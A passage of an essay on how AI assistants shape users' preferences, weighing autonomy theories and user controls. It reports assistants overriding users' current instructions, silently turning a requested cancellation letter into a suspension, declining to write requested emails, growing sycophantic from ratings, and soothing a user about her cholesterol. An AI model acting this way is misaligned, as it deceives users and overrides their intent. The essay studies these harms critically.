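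One objection is that the assistant may have shaped the second-order volition too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that a manipulated person's judgements about her desires may be as tainted as the desires. If each desire needs a higher-order desire to back it, the series never ends. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire. The philosopher Gary Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure", according to Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt eventually appealed to satisfaction, meaning that the person has no restless wish to be different, but a soothing assistant produces that same state.

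Frankfurt was willing to accept such results. He held that how someone came to identify with a desire makes no difference to whether they are responsible for acting on it. An advantage of this view is that nobody needs to sort good causes from bad ones, because everyone's character has causes they didn't choose. The drawback is that we must then say Alice and Owen do not differ in this respect if both wholeheartedly approve.

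Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, kept the hierarchy but added procedural constraints on how a person comes to identify with a desire. Outside influence must not "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Alice plausibly fails this test because the assistant influenced the feelings by which she would have judged the burgers, whereas Owen's assistant gave him more to judge by. But applying the test requires an account of which influences are alien, and Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions without being autonomous.

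### Whether the person would have resisted

John Christman judges whether a desire is autonomous by asking whether the person would have resisted the influence behind it. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) sets out Christman's three conditions. First, the person paid attention to how the desire was developing and didn't resist, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, the lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

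The test is whether Alice would have objected to how her desire was forming if she had known about it at the time. If someone had shown her in April that the assistant had told her ten times that one burger wouldn't hurt, she would probably have objected, because she had asked for help in refusing burgers. Her present desire is therefore not autonomous. Owen watched his taste develop and did the exercises willingly, so his taste passes the test. If his assistant had changed his taste by sneering at pop songs, he might well have objected too.

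Alice could order a salad at any time, but that doesn't make her desire autonomous. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, points out that hypnosis also works by making people prefer to do something, not by stopping them from doing other things. Autonomous desires don't have to be wise, in his view. His rationality condition requires only that people's beliefs not plainly contradict one another and that their preferences be transitive, so that someone who prefers salad to soup and soup to burgers also prefers salad to burgers. He also argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. For example, a dying woman might ask an assistant to keep her mind off her prognosis, and the resulting calm would be her own.

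Mele objects that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. If nothing was wrong with how Owen's taste developed but it no longer made sense to him, the test would still count it as autonomous. Christman told Mele that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) admits two further problems. First, what someone would have done can depend on accidents, such as whether Alice saw the transcripts on the day of a bad blood test. Second, people may hate how they came to love something. Christman says he might love playing the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. If Owen had found the daily listening exercises insufferable, the test, read strictly, would imply that his love of Bartók was not his own, which seems wrong.

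One could ask instead whether the person, on reflection, feels deeply alienated from the desire. The pianist and Owen don't. But final Alice may read all the transcripts and say she is grateful, so this test lets the person whom the assistant has changed judge whether the desire is her own. Christman's second condition could avoid this problem, because worry used to make Alice think about her diet, and removing it may have inhibited her reflection. Showing that it did would require evidence that she had stopped thinking about her diet, since she might have thought about it and changed her mind.

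### Sour grapes

A desire can also change because its object seems out of reach. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox thinks this only because he is sure he can't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him, as it would if justice meant satisfying people's wants. Elster calls preferences that form this way adaptive.

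Alice fits the pattern only partly. She could have eaten well but found it hard, and the assistant may have helped her decide that a goal she kept missing wasn't worth pursuing. Nadia fits it better. If months of cautious advice convince her that she could never lead a team, and she stops wanting to, her contentment doesn't justify the advice. Owen moved in the opposite direction, from what was easy for him towards something he couldn't yet enjoy.

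People who lose a leg often learn to care less about running, and few would call this a failure of autonomy. Elster's chapter opens with the prayer for serenity to accept what one can't change. His defenders can reply that the fox differs from someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, which philosophers call character planning. Bovens argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences.

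This suggests looking at what else Alice wants. If she still nags her brother about his cholesterol and hopes to see her grandchildren grow up, her new ease about burgers doesn't fit her other preferences. However, a more thorough assistant would have eased those concerns too, leaving her preferences consistent. Christman makes this point against theories that equate autonomy with coherence, since someone could manipulate a person's whole life in a coherent way.

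### Whether autonomy depends on other people

These tests examine a person's own desires and history. Relational accounts hold that autonomy also depends on the people around her. Feminist philosophers developed these accounts partly in response to cases of women who grow up believing that husbands have authority over wives, and still endorse this belief on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some accounts, including Marina Oshana's, on which a person living under someone else's command isn't autonomous even if she freely chose to live that way. Other accounts emphasise self-trust, which people gain partly because those around them treat them as competent.

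On these accounts, both cases depend on more than the assistant's method. Alice may have a blunt sister and a doctor who rings her, and she may easily do without the assistant. Owen may now discuss music only with the assistant, which picks what he hears next and calls his opinions perceptive. He could then be less autonomous than Alice, even though his taste developed in a better way.

The encyclopedia raises doubts about self-trust with two examples. Escaped slaves trusted their own judgement while everyone around them denied that they had any, and a brash teenager has confidence that is unwarranted. A sycophantic assistant could make many people as overconfident as the teenager. Someone who holds that recognition from others is part of autonomy can reply that it usually helps people become autonomous, but this reply makes recognition a cause of autonomy instead.

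A more general objection is that relational accounts build in a view of how people should live. A nun who vows obedience would fail Oshana's condition, however carefully she had considered the vow. Freyenhagen replies in *Autonomy's Substance* that, at least in liberal societies, an account of autonomy may imply some values as long as reasonable people can accept them. That may be enough for deciding who should have individual rights, which is his subject. But a company would be making a much stronger claim if it used such an account to decide which of its users' friendships were healthy.

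Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, go further and treat the self as something that forms through relationships. If they are right, a taste doesn't become foreign to Owen just because he acquired it through an assistant. They worry instead that an AI assistant responds from within the user's perspective, whereas a human assistant has her own place in the world. They argue that people come to understand themselves partly through others who see them from outside, even when this brings shame. A friend might tell Owen that he has become a bore about Bartók, but an assistant that had learned to please him probably wouldn't. Their argument is philosophical rather than empirical. A developer could try to address their concern by building an assistant that disagrees more.

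### What later approval proves

Alice and Owen might both give their assistants five stars. Approval is evidence that a change was good only if the person would have been less likely to approve of a bad one. Alice's assistant learned to soothe her because soothing satisfied her, so she would probably have approved even if her health hadn't improved. Owen's approval is better evidence, because he could have kept hearing furniture and said so, as he did for the first two months.

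Owen could test his approval by going a month without the assistant and seeing whether he still plays the quartets. He could also check whether he can recognise a poor performance, including one the assistant recommended. If the assistant had been flattering him, he might fail both tests while feeling just as enthusiastic.

Sharma and colleagues needed a rule for this when they used a model to look for distorted values in conversations with Claude. Under their instructions, a change counts as genuine moral learning if the user thinks about the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. They also exclude cases where the AI helps someone put into words a value they already held, or corrects a factual mistake and the person's values adjust. Without such exclusions, every successful argument would count as harm. But a soothed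 Alice might also report, after some thought, that her new attitude felt authentic. Identifying her case would require knowing what she wanted a year ago and whether the assistant had told her the truth about cholesterol.

Ignoring later approval would be no better, because initial Owen was a poor judge of the quartets when he couldn't yet follow them. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* gives weight to several selves instead of picking one as the judge. Suppose initial Alice rates the soothed life at 20 and a healthy one at 80. After the soothing, she would rate her life at 90. If she had kept up her diet instead, she would rate it at only 50, because the effort is tiring. With a weight of *w* on the later self and 1 − *w* on the initial one, the soothed life scores 20 + 70*w* and the healthy life 80 − 30*w*. The soothed life scores higher when *w* is above 0.6.

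Alice might defend a weight that high, since she will spend many more years as her later self. But if a more skilful assistant could raise the 90 to 120, a weight of 0.47 would be enough. An assistant's influence therefore scores better the more it can make people love whatever it turns them into. That is a reason not to let a company use Pettigrew's method to justify changing people, though it is only a weak objection to Pettigrew, who was advising people on their own choices. Alice also can't use the method to find out whether a desire is her own, only to decide which life to choose.

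### Seeking a value one doesn't have yet

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work towards values they don't yet have. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she suspects classical music is worth more than she can hear in it. She doesn't yet have a music lover's reasons for listening, but if she listened only to get a good grade, she wouldn't be trying to love the music. Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic" because she acts on a grasp of something good that she knows is partial and expects to improve.

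This describes Owen well. He changed gradually, and at each stage he could have discovered that the quartets had nothing to offer him. He never had to choose in a single step between his old self and one he couldn't imagine, as Paul's would-be vampires must. Alice was also an aspirant, since she had asked for help in becoming healthier. But her assistant gave her an attitude she never sought and ended her pursuit of the one she wanted.

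But people acquire many good tastes without aspiring to them. Owen might have heard a quartet through a neighbour's wall and loved it at once. Aspiration doesn't guarantee a good process either, because people who join cults are often looking for something higher that they only dimly understand. A defender of Callard can answer that aspirants are trying to learn, so a good mentor lets them find out when they are wrong. If Owen's assistant praised everything he said, he would have trouble telling whether he was hearing more in the music or just enjoying the praise.

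### Which changes are legitimate

Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They draw on several existing rules, including Sunstein's that an influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice, and Thaler's against "sludge", such as making it needlessly slow or complicated for people to do what is good for them. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to want influences on their preferences to be free of manipulation, intended to serve their interests and helpful in reaching their goals.

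Alice's assistant fails the rule about goals because it worked against hers. Owen's passes, but only because he already half wanted to love the quartets. If he had never mentioned them, the rule would not support an assistant that introduced him to Bartók, although many people would thank a friend for doing so.

They also propose that preferences depend partly on capability, because people tend to prefer what they find easier to do. This may explain the contrast better. Owen's preference changed as he learned to follow four instruments where he used to hear noise, whereas Alice learned to do nothing new. A new skill doesn't by itself make a change good, since a pickpocket may also come to enjoy his work as he gets better at it. But Owen gained an ability and can still play his old songs.

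One could also ask what a user would want with full information, plenty of time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions itself expresses a second-order preference, since some people feel their true preferences show when they are emotional. Alice might say that eating a burger with friends on a Friday reveals more about her than a resolution made after a check-up.

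Nora Ammann judges a change in someone's values by how it came about. Her essays *The Value Change Problem* argue that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person determines the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Owen could do all of this. Alice could have switched her assistant off, but she didn't know there was anything to stop. Ammann thinks it is unclear whether the change is legitimate when a recommendation system gets someone to love jazz by showing them one video after another, because the person neither sought the change nor faced anything like a cult's coercion.

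A change in someone's values can be legitimate even if they can't stop or reverse it. Parents can't undo having a child, for example, and their values may go on changing for years. Being able to reverse course matters more when someone else is directing the change and the person can't see where it leads.

The second half of Ammann's claim applies to lock-in, as when an assistant plays Owen only pop songs and he never finds out what his aunt heard in Bartók. Schiller and colleagues call the result an "essentialist self 2.0". They also describe an assistant that exploits people's changeability by constantly adapting to keep them engaged, and they suspect that the most effective products would do both. A rule against changing users would stop only some of this behavior.

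### If every preference has outside causes

A sceptic may say that all these theories describe something that doesn't exist. Owen got his first tastes from his parents, the radio and his school friends, and nobody asked his permission. Christman accepts that no person is self-made. The philosopher Galen Strawson went further and concluded from this kind of argument that free action is conceptually impossible.

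If a preference had to be free of outside influence to be someone's own, no preference would qualify, and the standard would not help us compare Alice with Owen. The encyclopedia describes a more modest requirement, defended by Will Kymlicka, that people can examine any one of their values while relying on the others for the time being. Owen, for example, can ask whether he really likes Bartók without also doubting his love for his aunt.

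That kind of examination depends on a person's ability to find fault with an influence, so it matters how the influence affects that ability. Owen's assistant improved his ear, which he can use to reject its recommendations. Alice's assistant removed the worry that would have made her question its advice and played down the facts that would have supported the worry. Both users still depend on outside influences, but Owen is much better placed to discover if his assistant was wrong.

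Curing a fear of flying removes a worry without harming the person. To tell that case apart from Alice's, we need to consider the facts about aeroplanes and cholesterol as well as what the person wants. This standard is therefore less neutral than Christman's, and it gives less guidance where there are no such facts, as when an assistant changes how much someone cares about ambition compared with leisure.

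## How users can steer an assistant, and what weakens their control

Owen could find out that his assistant was wrong about a performance because he had learned to listen, but finding an error doesn't correct it. Suppose Alice's sister remarks in April that Alice never mentions her heart any more, and Alice wonders whether the assistant is the reason. To steer the assistant, she has to notice its influence, decide whether she minds, and give a correction, such as "stop telling me one burger won't hurt". The correction then has to work, and she has to check that it did, or she won't know whether to try something else.

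The attempt fails if any step fails. Suppose a user had an 80 percent chance of getting through each of the five steps. Her chance of completing all five would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). If a company made one step foolproof, say by adding a perfect button for corrections, her chance would rise only to 41 percent.

The assistant also affects some steps more than others. It can hardly stop Alice from typing a correction, but it may have changed the preferences she uses to judge. If she checks by asking it whether it has stopped, she relies on its honesty.

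### What each control does

| Control | Notice | Judge | Correct | Take effect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Viewing memory | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Deleting memory | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Switching personalisation off | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Rating answers | No | No | Partly | Hardly | No |
| Leaving | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

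Alice can use custom instructions to write a correction in her own words, but only once she has noticed the problem. Even then, her instructions may have little effect on the model's responses.

Instructions can also go out of date. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to 530 people who had described their ideal AI in 2023 and showed them their descriptions about two years later. Ninety-two percent agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, but 47 percent changed something when given the chance to edit it, though usually not much. People can easily agree with their own old words, so a company that wants to know whether an instruction is still right should show it to the user in an editable box.

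Viewing an assistant's memory helps a user notice what it has kept, but what it shows may be incomplete. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested this with two invented users whose personal details were too unusual for an assistant to guess. In June and July 2026, these users chatted with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and the researchers then questioned the assistants to see what they had retained. On average, the memory visible to users held about 20 percent less than the assistants had stored.

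Assistants may also store some information by accident. When the invented users pasted in text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", as a forwarded email might, Copilot stored 25 percent more and Claude 15 percent more.

Jarin and colleagues found that deleting everything greatly reduced what the assistants disclosed, but all five still gave away some details afterwards, including some about health and self-harm. The study used only two invented users, so it can't give a reliable rate for real ones, but it does show that a user can't assume the delete button has worked.

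*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) describes one way that information can survive deletion. A user mentions where she lives and then deletes those messages, but someone can still work out the place from the assistant's later replies. An assistant may also keep a fact but avoid saying it, so *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) recommends checking the memory as well as the answers. An ordinary user can check only the answers. Even if Alice could delete every trace of her cholesterol from the assistant, this would not bring back her worry about it.

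Switching personalisation off stops the assistant from using what it has stored, and lets Alice compare its new answers with its earlier ones. The assistant can still draw inferences from the current chat, and other people's ratings still affect its answers. Most users also have to switch personalisation off themselves. Jarin and colleagues looked at seven assistants with long-term memory and found that all but Mistral's had it on by default.

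A rating is a weak correction because it shows only whether someone found something good or bad. It also does little to improve the assistant for the person who gives it. Kirk and colleagues trained one model to adapt to each participant's past ratings and another on everyone's ratings combined. On a 100-point scale, people rated the individually adapted model 5.8 points above an ordinary one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it, so adapting to a person's own ratings added about 1.5 points.

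Ratings can also push the assistant in the wrong direction. Participants gave higher ratings to answers that were more sycophantic or more like a friend's, and training on those ratings made the models more sycophantic by half a point on a 10-point scale and more inclined to act like a friend by 0.6 points. Alice could rate every answer conscientiously and still help produce the assistant that soothes her. An assistant can also change people's decisions without changing how they rate it, as happened with the investors in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

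Leaving is the only control that is certain to stop the assistant from influencing Alice further, and she can check for herself that she has left. But she loses everything useful the assistant did as well as the soothing, and leaving doesn't undo the changes to her preferences.

### Which kinds of personalisation people accept

Kirk and colleagues also asked their participants about six ways of personalising an assistant. People rated each from 0 to 100 on whether it would make the AI more useful, whether it would let them keep control over how the AI personalised its answers, and whether they would be comfortable with it. The researchers called a method active if the user supplies the information on purpose and passive if the system infers or collects it. The average ratings, rounded, were as follows:

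| Method | Type | Usefulness | Autonomy | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user writes | Active | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Age, gender, education and the like | Passive | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | Passive | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | Passive | 41 | 34 | 32 |

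Across all three questions, active methods averaged 74.2 and passive ones 52.5. The gap was 17 points for usefulness, 22 for autonomy and 26 for comfort, so people saw some use in being watched but did not like it. The clearest example is chat history, which people found almost as useful as rating answers but scored 12 points lower for autonomy. The memory features of current assistants depend on chat history. The camera, which came last, is the closest to Brodey's red room.

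Participants gave these opinions about short descriptions just after spending most of an hour rating answers, which may have made rating seem more natural. Someone who gave the same score to all three questions would also look consistent, and the scores were closely correlated. More importantly, the autonomy question was about control over the personalisation. A user may control every input to an assistant and still not notice how its answers are affecting her, and the popularity of ratings suggests that people don't have that danger in mind.

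### When an assistant holds the user to her past

People may like written instructions best because they expect an assistant to follow them. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) examines what happens when a new instruction conflicts with a long conversation. Yang calls it lock-in when an assistant lets its accumulated picture of the user override the user's current request without the user's permission.

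In one experiment, six models each spent ten rounds advising a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive stayed sure of the decision in some conversations, wavered in some, and came to regret it in others. He then reversed himself and asked for a message that did the opposite, such as an email offering Alex the job back.

The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. When Yang gave five of the models the same requests with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 messages, so the requests themselves did not cause the failures. Newer models have replaced these and may behave differently.

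Much of this resistance can be defended. The executive gave no reason for his reversal, and a good human adviser might have asked for one. Of Claude's 41 failures to deliver, 38 were requests to explain or reconsider rather than refusals. But 71 of the 197 messages the models wrote contained changes nobody had asked for, such as apologies. In a second scenario, a founder decided after a long discussion to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote an email that said so plainly in only 9 of 90 runs. In 36 runs it turned the decision into a pause or a delay, and in the other 45 it didn't supply the email.

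Yang then tested whether people would catch such a change. In July 2026, 360 American adults imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter urging others to invest. Later in the story, a leading investor pulled out. All participants decided to withdraw completely and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted six versions of the assistant's replies and randomly assigned each participant to one.

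In one version, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of canceling it, and didn't mention the difference. Of the 60 people who received this letter, 45 (75 percent) sent it, seven got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. The assistant corrected the letter only if people said it should announce their exit. If they complained only about the wording, it polished the letter and left the suspension in. Among the 60 people whose assistant did as they asked, 53 sent a cancellation.

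The first step in steering an assistant is noticing what it has done, and most people who received the altered letter seem not to have noticed the change. On a 7-point scale of how far the assistant had questioned their decision, they gave an average rating of 2.57, compared with 2.52 from people whose assistant had obeyed.

Some of the 45 had sent a letter that matched what they wanted. Afterwards, 34 said they now preferred to suspend, and only 11 said they still wanted to cancel. The letter may have changed some minds, but 43 percent of the people with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension, so many would have come to prefer it anyway. Yang asked people only after they had sent the letters, so could not tell who had noticed the change and accepted it.

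In the other four versions, the assistant challenged the decision openly or asked whether the person wanted to hear its view. Only 47 to 61 percent then sent a letter, but every letter sent was a cancellation. Asking permission to comment deterred about as many people as blunt resistance did. Yang therefore suggests reserving such questions for high-stakes decisions, and says that when a document the assistant drafts departs from the user's instruction, the assistant should point this out separately and get the user's approval.

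The money was imaginary, and people might have read more carefully with their own savings at stake. Participants also couldn't edit the letter themselves, though most people could at home, and the history was one long exchange rather than months of stored memory.

An assistant can keep to an earlier instruction without locking the user in. Yang describes a programmer who told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. When he later asked for complete code, it declined, and he was delighted. Like Alice, he had chosen to bind himself in advance, as Ulysses did, but nobody in the letter experiment had asked the assistant to protect an earlier decision.

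### Putting a limit on influence

Since users often fail to notice an influence, developers could limit it in advance. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring, at each step *t*, the gap Δ(*t*) between the user's average preference expected under the assistant and the average expected under a baseline. Developers would keep the sum of these gaps within a budget *B* and each gap below a maximum. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum as a limit on speed.

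Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much Alice likes fast food. Without the assistant it would stay at 0.50.

| Step | With the assistant | Baseline | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

With a budget of 0.20, the assistant may not take the third step, because the total would reach 0.30.

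The rule wouldn't even let Alice's taste stay at 0.60, because the third gap would be 0.10 and the total 0.25, which is over the limit. The assistant would have to bring her back to 0.55 at the third step and to 0.50 from then on. The sum of the gaps depends on how long a change lasts as well as how large it is, so any lasting change eventually exceeds the limit. That might suit Alice, but Owen's assistant would have to make him stop loving Bartók. Developers could avoid this by limiting the largest gap instead of the sum.

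Capping each gap also doesn't quite limit how fast Alice's taste changes. A maximum of 0.12 would forbid the third step in the table, although her taste moves by the same 0.05 each time, but it would allow a sudden jump of 0.12 at the start. To limit speed, developers would have to cap the difference between one gap and the next.

Comparing averages can also miss influence. If an assistant were equally likely to raise or lower Alice's taste by 0.20, the average would equal the baseline and the measured influence would be zero. Developers could fix this by measuring the distance from the baseline in each possible outcome, then averaging those distances.

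### Who sets the baseline, and how to measure it

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the company compares its personalised assistant with its own unpersonalised one, which would have moved Alice to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.59. The gaps are then 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, which total 0.12 and fall well within the budget, even though Alice still ends up at 0.65. This could happen in practice, because in Google DeepMind's five-day trial a chatbot without memory produced most of the changes that the personalised ones did.

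Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting. It will often be as little intervention as possible, but for an educational assistant it might be what a human tutor would have done. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate if someone's preferences are already developing badly, as in addiction. For example, a limit that protected a smoker's wish to smoke would not help him.

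The company has the data to choose a baseline but also an interest in choosing a lenient one. The user has the best claim to decide what she wants to become, but an assistant that has already influenced her may influence this choice too. It would therefore be sensible for users to choose before they start, and for someone independent of the company to approve the baseline for subjects such as health and money. Owen could then ask for a tutor's baseline in music and keep a strict one for everything else.

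To measure the gap, a company could withhold the assistant's personalisation, or the whole assistant, from a random group of users who agreed to this, and regularly offer everyone the same choices. When preferences can't be observed directly, Kanwal and Tran likewise suggest comparing how people would act in one fixed situation. But such a comparison measures groups, so it can miss large effects on a few people. If the assistant moved one user in ten by 0.50 and did not affect the rest, the average gap would be only 0.05, which looks harmless. The method is therefore better suited to testing a product than to protecting an individual user such as Alice.

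Kanwal and Tran also propose that an assistant should not increase the factual errors in the beliefs on which a user's preferences depend. This rule needs no baseline for her tastes. It would forbid the assistant from playing down her cholesterol, which a doctor could verify, but would still allow it to comfort her with carefully selected facts.

### Breaks, second opinions and audits

A user can roughly compare life with and without personalisation by taking breaks from it. Alice, for example, could switch it off every other week and note what she ate and what she worried about. She should choose the weeks in advance, or she may take breaks only when she already distrusts the assistant. If her worries return in the weeks without personalisation, she has some evidence that it affects them. If they don't, she has learned little, because a lasting influence would carry over into the breaks.

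She could also put the same question to an assistant that has no information about her. She should write the question herself, because a summary by her own assistant may leave out whatever it has been playing down. The two answers may differ for a good reason, such as a medicine that only her own assistant has been told about. She can then add such facts one at a time to see which of them changes the advice.

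Outside auditors can find things that no single user could, as Jarin and colleagues did when they planted details and looked for them after deletion. Auditors can also send an assistant messages from thousands of invented patients and count how often it tells them not to worry. But because invented patients have no preferences to change, only a trial with real users can show how the assistant's answers affect people.

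### An assistant that imitates its user

All these remedies check the assistant from outside. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) instead proposes making the assistant as much like its user as possible, so that it has no separate aims to steer her toward. He argues that today's chatbots serve their owners, who gain from advertising and subscriptions. A "guardian angel" would be a model trained on one person's emails, chats and notes until it could predict what she would say and choose. It would do her work, screen her messages for manipulation, and ask her when it was unsure.

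The model would keep training indefinitely, updating its own weights each time the user corrected it, whereas ordinary assistants only add a note to a file. It would ask many questions at first and eventually a few hard ones a day. Branwen treats the user's time as something to conserve, which reverses the incentive to keep people chatting, and the questions make the design more like Pask's conversations than a thermostat. He expects it to cost more than $1,000 a month. He has founded a startup to build it, and in summer 2026 he was exploring a prototype trained on his own writings. He has published no results on how it affects a user.

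The obvious danger is that a model that learns from what a user has already said would keep her from changing her mind. It will answer letters, filter news and even take part in politics for her based on her old opinions. If she is beginning to doubt one of them, the filter may keep out the article that would have settled the matter.

Branwen is aware of this. One of his principles is that the assistant should help its user develop her ideals and personality and not settle for "mediocrity and stasis". Another is that any guidance it gives her must derive from her. Because the assistant learns from every correction, it can follow her when she changes.

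But she has to notice that a correction is needed. In Yang's experiment, 45 of the 60 people who received the altered letter sent it, and people would probably find a draft in their own style harder to question. If the system treats each draft she approves as further evidence of who she is, it will also learn from the drafts she approved without noticing a problem.

The model might change Alice as well as freeze her as she is. Branwen wants the user to look at the model's work and think, "that is what I would have said—but better". If Alice often thinks so, she may start to adopt the model's idea of a better Alice as her own. In his plan, she alone judges the model's quality, and strong encryption keeps her data from outsiders, which protects her privacy but leaves auditors with little to examine.

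### Protections that do not rest on the user

The European Union's AI Act (2024) bans some manipulation whether or not anyone notices it or complains. The ban has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), all of the following must be true:

- The AI system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
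- Their objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Alice's case meets several of these conditions. An assistant that plays down her cholesterol impairs her ability to make an informed decision, and if she gives up her diet as a result, serious harm to her health is reasonably likely. The word "purposefully" is harder to satisfy. Under the Act's preamble, a provider need not have intended the harm, and an effect on behaviour is enough for the second condition. But a company could still argue that the soothing was an accident of training rather than a purposeful technique.

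The condition about Alice's decision also requires a baseline, because someone must show what she would have done without the assistant. The ban covers harmful decisions rather than changed preferences, so if an assistant gradually made people care less about their friends, a regulator would have trouble naming the decision or proving that the harm was significant. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't require a hidden or deceptive technique, but it still requires significant harm.

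Companies can set themselves broader rules. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The foundation is faithfulness, which means that the models should serve what people value, within OpenAI's limits and subject to human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value.

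The word "ordinarily" matters for Alice because when she orders fast food after months of soothing, her instruction may be a poor signal of what she would value if she had the facts. But a model allowed to set aside instructions could easily do what Yang's models did to the founder's email. Treating human agency as a separate value suggests that the model should instead tell her what it has been playing down, correct that, and then do as she asks.

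How much this protects her depends on what happens when preserving her agency conflicts with pleasing her. Zhou and colleagues list preserving user agency among the aims that a system should not simply weigh against its other aims. OpenAI can revise its document at any time, and a company's intentions don't guarantee a model's behaviour, as the sycophantic update of 2025 showed. Outsiders can at least compare the published values with what the models do.

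### The charge of paternalism

Someone might object that all such protections treat adults like children. Final Alice is content and has not asked for protection. If she likes an assistant that reassures her, a regulator who forbids it replaces her view of a good life with his own. People are allowed to choose flattering friends and read only newspapers that match their views, so it would be strange to deny them a flattering assistant.

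The best reply is that most of these rules restrain the company and leave Alice's choices alone. Under the AI Act, she may eat what she likes and ask an assistant to help her enjoy it, but the company may not get her to eat or enjoy something by deceiving her in a way likely to ruin her health. Similarly, a ban on selling mislabelled food doesn't treat shoppers as children, because it lets them rely on the label when they choose.

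This reply works less well for a limit on total influence, which would also stop an honest assistant from changing a user who wants it to. Owen could fairly call that paternalistic. He should be able to lift the limit for a purpose he names, such as learning to love string quartets. Permission to change him in any way at all would be harder to justify, because he could not know what he was agreeing to.
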